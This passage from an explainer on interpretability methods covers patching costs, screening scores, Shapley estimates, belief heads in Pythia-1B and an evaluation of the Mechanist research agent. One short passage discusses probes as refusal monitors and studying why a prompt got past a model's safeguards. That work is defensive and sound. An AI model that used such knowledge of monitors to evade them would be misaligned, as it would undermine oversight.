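4. How many components are there? A researcher can patch a few dozen layers directly but usually needs a cheaper score for neurons. Kramár and colleagues give a second reason for this division: smaller components have more nearly linear effects, so gradients estimate them better. For whole layers, they suggest ordinary patching. SAE features are less of a problem than their number suggests, because most are inactive on any one input and zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing.
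5. What would a mistake cost? Someone exploring a model may be able to live with a rough ranking. Someone who wants to disable a harmful behavior needs to know whether other components can still produce it.

A researcher first decides what claim to support, then chooses a method, because more data can't make up for the wrong kind of evidence. For example, a probe measures only whether information can be decoded from a model's activations, even if it is trained on a million examples.

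Even for the same concept, some uses require more precision than others. Joshi and colleagues point out that a linear classifier works just as well when a method recovers the model's internal variables only as unknown mixtures of one another, because the classes remain linearly separable. Steering requires separating the group of dimensions that belongs to the concept, and editing a fact requires separating the individual variables. Joshi and colleagues present these as theoretical minimums and leave open whether meeting them is enough in practice.

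### Ratings of the six families

Zhang and colleagues rate the six families in their survey on several of these points.

| Family | Causal strength | Cost | Access | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude analysis | Correlational | Low | Activations or weights | A large value may not be necessary |
| Vocabulary projection | Correlational | Low | Layer states and unembedding matrix | The vector may not line up with the vocabulary |
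| Probing | Weak | Medium | Layer states and labeled data | The model may not use what the probe reads |
| Gradient detection | Moderate | Medium | Gradients or weights | Describes small changes and may fail sanity checks |
| Causal attribution | Strong | High | Activations, layer states or weights | Expensive, and the intervention may cause artifacts |
| Circuit discovery | Strong | High | Activations, gradients, layer states and weights | Sensitive to the setup and contrast inputs |

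The table is a reasonable first guide, but some of its ratings are too coarse to choose by, most clearly those for circuit discovery. ACDC does take a lot of compute, because it tests connections one at a time. But edge attribution patching, as the survey explains, scores every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, which is no more than attribution patching needs. Its scores are estimates, so the rating "strong" applies to a circuit found this way only after the researcher has tested the chosen connections together.

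The strength column mixes kinds of evidence with degrees of strength, so readers can't tell whether "weak" is better or worse than "correlational". All three families with these labels observe the model without changing it. "Correlational" also understates the evidence from projection in one respect, because projecting a component's output gives its direct contribution to a logit by simple arithmetic.

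Under access, the table lists labeled data for probing but no contrast inputs for patching, although good contrast inputs can take as much work to produce as labeled data. It also doesn't distinguish reading activations from overwriting them. A bigger gap is that the cost column omits the number of components.

### Counting the passes

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons, for a total of 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons. The table shows how many passes various searches take on 100 prompts, not counting the 100 unmodified runs used as the baseline for ablation.

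| Search | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero each layer | 3,200 | 0 |
| Zero each head | 102,400 | 0 |
| Zero each neuron | 45,875,200 | 0 |
| Activation × gradient for every neuron | 100 | 100 |
| Attribution patching for every neuron | 200 | 100 |
| Activation × gradient, then zero the top 1,000 neurons | 100,100 | 100 |
| Shapley values for heads from 100 random orders | 10,240,100 | 0 |

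A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Zeroing each neuron separately requires about 45.9 million forward passes, so it takes roughly 150,000 times as much computation as multiplying activations by gradients. Restarting each run at the ablated layer would save about half of the work, because nothing before that layer changes, but the ratio would still be roughly 75,000. Testing each token position separately would multiply the number of ablation runs by the length of the prompt, whereas one backward pass gives a gradient at every position.

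A "high" compute requirement can thus mean anything from a few thousand runs to tens of millions. For layers, and often for heads, a researcher may as well measure the effects directly.

Calculating exact Shapley values for 1,024 heads would require evaluating about 10³⁰⁸ combinations. The exact calculation is impractical even for 32 whole layers. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) puts it at 32 × 2³² evaluations, or about 137 billion. Reusing each combination's result for all the layers would reduce this to 2³², still about 4.3 billion.

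The estimate in the table comes from adding the heads one at a time in random orders. Each order takes about 1,024 evaluations on 100 prompts each, so 100 orders take 10.2 million forward passes. The standard error of a head's score is then a tenth of the standard deviation of its contribution across orders, and halving the error would take four times as many orders. *CoKV* (2025), which uses a variant of the Shapley value to decide how much memory each head gets, proves a bound that depends on the error in the same way and grows slightly faster than the number of heads.

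A researcher can reduce the number of forward passes in two ways. One is to use a single random order per prompt, which takes 102,500 forward passes, about as many as zeroing each head once, but gives noisier scores. The other is to shortlist ten heads and leave the rest at their normal values. Ten heads have 1,024 combinations, so computing exact Shapley values on 100 prompts takes 102,400 forward passes. Shortlisting is a good way to use Shapley values when the researcher suspects that some of the ten heads are redundant.

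### What the first screen misses

Screening with a quick score makes large searches feasible, but the researcher won't test an important neuron that the score ranks too low. Kramár and colleagues note that these misses are hard to fix without testing everything, which screening is meant to avoid.

Huang and Liu (2026) came close to such a miss in *When Every Choice Is Correct*. They studied why language models favor certain numbers, such as 17, when free to pick any number in a range. In Qwen3-4B, they scored neurons in two ways, both using the change in a neuron's activation between prompts with different ranges. One score multiplied this change by the gradient of the log-odds between two complete numbers. The other multiplied it by the projection of the neuron's output weights onto the numbers' first digits. The neuron that later did best in the intervention test ranked 1st by gradient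 but 31st by projection.

Each list held only the 20 neurons that scored highest on its measure, so projection alone would have missed this one. Zeroing it raised the share of replies that were 17 from 2% to 77% on new wordings of a request for a number from 1 to 40. Pooling the two lists meant it was tested, although Huang and Liu had already come across it in earlier exploratory ablations. Pooling can't recover neurons that both screens exclude, and here both excluded every neuron outside the last quarter of the layers.

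Pooling works best when the scores have different weaknesses. A researcher can also keep each component's highest score on any single prompt along with its average, because averaging hides components that matter for only one prompt. Kramár and colleagues observed such components, for instance ones that responded to a particular name.

A researcher can also test components in groups, then search within the groups that have large effects. Dividing Llama's neurons into groups of 64 gives 7,168 groups, and testing each group on 100 prompts takes 716,800 forward passes. Group testing can expose redundant neurons if they fall into the same group, but opposite effects within a group may cancel out.

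Kramár and colleagues check a shortlist using random subsets of components instead of fixed groups. To calculate an upper bound on missed effects, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component with the average effect of those that don't. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, which isn't true when components are redundant.

In this case, the violation can be useful. Suppose each of the five upstream units in the seven-unit network is included in a subset with probability p, and every unit in the subset takes its contrast value. F loses the 4 points from m only when the subset includes both e1 and e2. Subsets with e1 therefore lower F by 4p more, on average, than subsets without it. With p = 0.01 the difference is 0.04, and e1 looks unimportant. With p = 0.5 it is 2, the same as e1's Shapley value. Kramár and colleagues treat this dependence on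 p as a bias because they want to measure the effect of patching e1 alone, which is zero. Larger subsets are better for a researcher worried about redundancy.

A few exact measurements can also improve the approximate scores, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang showed for attribution patching, but the sample has to cover all score levels. When they corrected the remaining estimates using only the errors of top-ranked neurons, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

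Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on the task. Zhang, Zheng and Wang aimed to keep the summed errors on Gemma 2 9B to at most 1% of the total size of the true effects. On the Mary and John task, the correction met this target in 2.08 seconds per layer, while patching neurons in order of their estimated effects took 16.37 seconds. On verb agreement, patching the top 32 neurons met it in 0.43 seconds, compared with 1.25 for the correction. On factual recall, the correction missed the target, with an error of 1.20%. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so a researcher who wants only those gains little from correcting the rest.

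Corrections learned from earlier prompts suit studies that use many prompts. Where they improved estimates of average effects, they were projected to save computing time only after 500 to 2,700 prompts. But on one task in Qwen 2.5 7B, they increased the error by 52%.

Zhang and Wang use a diagnostic score to decide which estimates to correct. At one threshold, it flagged 7% of components in Pythia-410M and 19% in Gemma 2 2B, and correcting these lowered the median error by 10% and 30%, respectively. Patching the flagged components would take less computation than correcting their estimates.

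Whatever the screen, it makes sense to finish by ablating all the selected components together. If the behavior survives, the search has missed something.

### The belief heads in Pythia-1B

*Mechanist* used a screen and then a test to study how models deal with a false belief. In one example, the prompt says James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. An attributed-belief question asks where James thinks the final is (Los Angeles), and a reality question asks where it actually is (New Jersey). A third kind of question asks for the fact without mentioning James. The model gets credit for giving the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

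The system's goal was to identify which attention heads the model uses for each question, and it had 227 facts, each with a false alternative. A second goal was to follow the heads through training, so the system used the Pythia and OLMo models, whose developers have released intermediate versions.

The system screened heads by ranking their Fisher scores separately for each kind of question and excluding heads that also scored highly on the plain factual questions. In Pythia-1B, head 1 in layer 4 ranked first for attributed belief. Head 1 in layer 9, head 5 in layer 7 and head 1 in layer 12 were among the highest for reality.

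The test was zero ablation. Perplexity, in the last column, measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Heads set to zero | Attributed belief | Reality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.78 | 7.96 |
| Layer 4, head 1 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 8.05 |
| The three reality heads | 1.00 | 0.21 | 8.23 |

The system accepts a set of heads only if the ablation meets four conditions:

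- Accuracy on the target question falls by at least 0.30.
- The fall exceeds the average for random heads by at least two standard deviations, based on 20 random sets with the same number of heads.
- Accuracy on each of the other two kinds of question falls by no more than 0.10.
- Perplexity rises by no more than 5%.

A model must also score above chance on the target question. Under these rules, the search can end without finding a clean set of heads, whereas a top-ten list always returns ten. The system found no clean set in Pythia-410M. In Pythia-2.8B, one head was enough for attributed belief, but the set for reality contained 25 heads.

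Pythia-1B has only 128 heads, so the system could have zeroed each of them without a screen. The screen was more useful for finding the three reality heads, because there are 341,376 possible sets of three.

The ablations are good evidence that the model uses these heads to answer the questions, but weaker evidence that the heads represent beliefs. Both ablations pushed accuracy on the target question well below 0.5, so the model mostly preferred the opposite answer rather than guessing. For both questions, the prompt also contains the false answer, so a head that promotes or suppresses repeating a recently mentioned city could produce the same pattern. None of the four conditions rules this out. A prompt that mentions Los Angeles without describing anyone's beliefs would be a useful control.

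### When a probe is enough

The next step in the same study needed only a probe, a small neural network trained to recognize the kind of question from the residual stream at two adjacent layers. Depending on the kind of question, the system amplified either the attributed-belief head or the reality heads to improve the model's answers. On new facts, this raised Pythia-1B's accuracy by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for a hint in the prompt.

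Only the probe's classification matters here, not whether the model uses the information that the probe reads. A fair comparison would be a classifier that reads the prompt's text, since phrases such as "In reality" indicate the kind of question.

A probe that predicts refusal might be good enough for a monitor that warns of a harmful answer before the model writes it. But an engineer could not use the probe alone to determine which layer to change to make the model refuse. As Joshi and colleagues explain, an earlier layer might represent another concept that affects both the probed layer and the refusal. In that case, changing the probed layer might not affect refusal. To find out, the engineer has to replace the layer's activations and measure how often the model refuses. If the aim is to explain why one particular prompt got past the model's safeguards, the engineer has to intervene on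 that prompt, because an average over many prompts may not apply to it.

### Leaving the choice to an AI system

*Mechanist* chooses its own methods. To test how well it chooses, its developers gave it the main claim from each of 16 interpretability papers, without the paper or its code, and asked it to reproduce the findings. They gave the same task to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and AI Scientist, an earlier system for automating AI research. Three human experts and two language models graded the results.

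Of the four grades, the one for experimental design comes closest to measuring the choice of method. It covers whether the methods suit the claim, whether causal claims rest on real interventions, and whether the experiment has proper controls and well-tuned settings. The experts gave *Mechanist* 83.3% for design, its lowest grade, compared with 87.2% for its use of data, 92.2% for carrying out the experiments and 86.5% for analysis. Claude Code scored about 9 to 13 points lower across the four grades, and AI Scientist 31 to 38 points lower.

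Some of Claude Code's errors were poor choices of method. In one steering experiment that called for recursive feature machines, which find directions from gradients, it used contrastive activation addition instead. It also steered at a fixed strength, while *Mechanist* tuned the strength on separate data.

The experts ranked *Mechanist* first in all nine research topics, but it had the highest language-model grades in only five. The 16 papers average fewer than two per topic, so the results for single topics are weak evidence. *Mechanist* also has separate agents that check its experiments and send faulty ones back for revision, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead comes from choosing better methods at the start.
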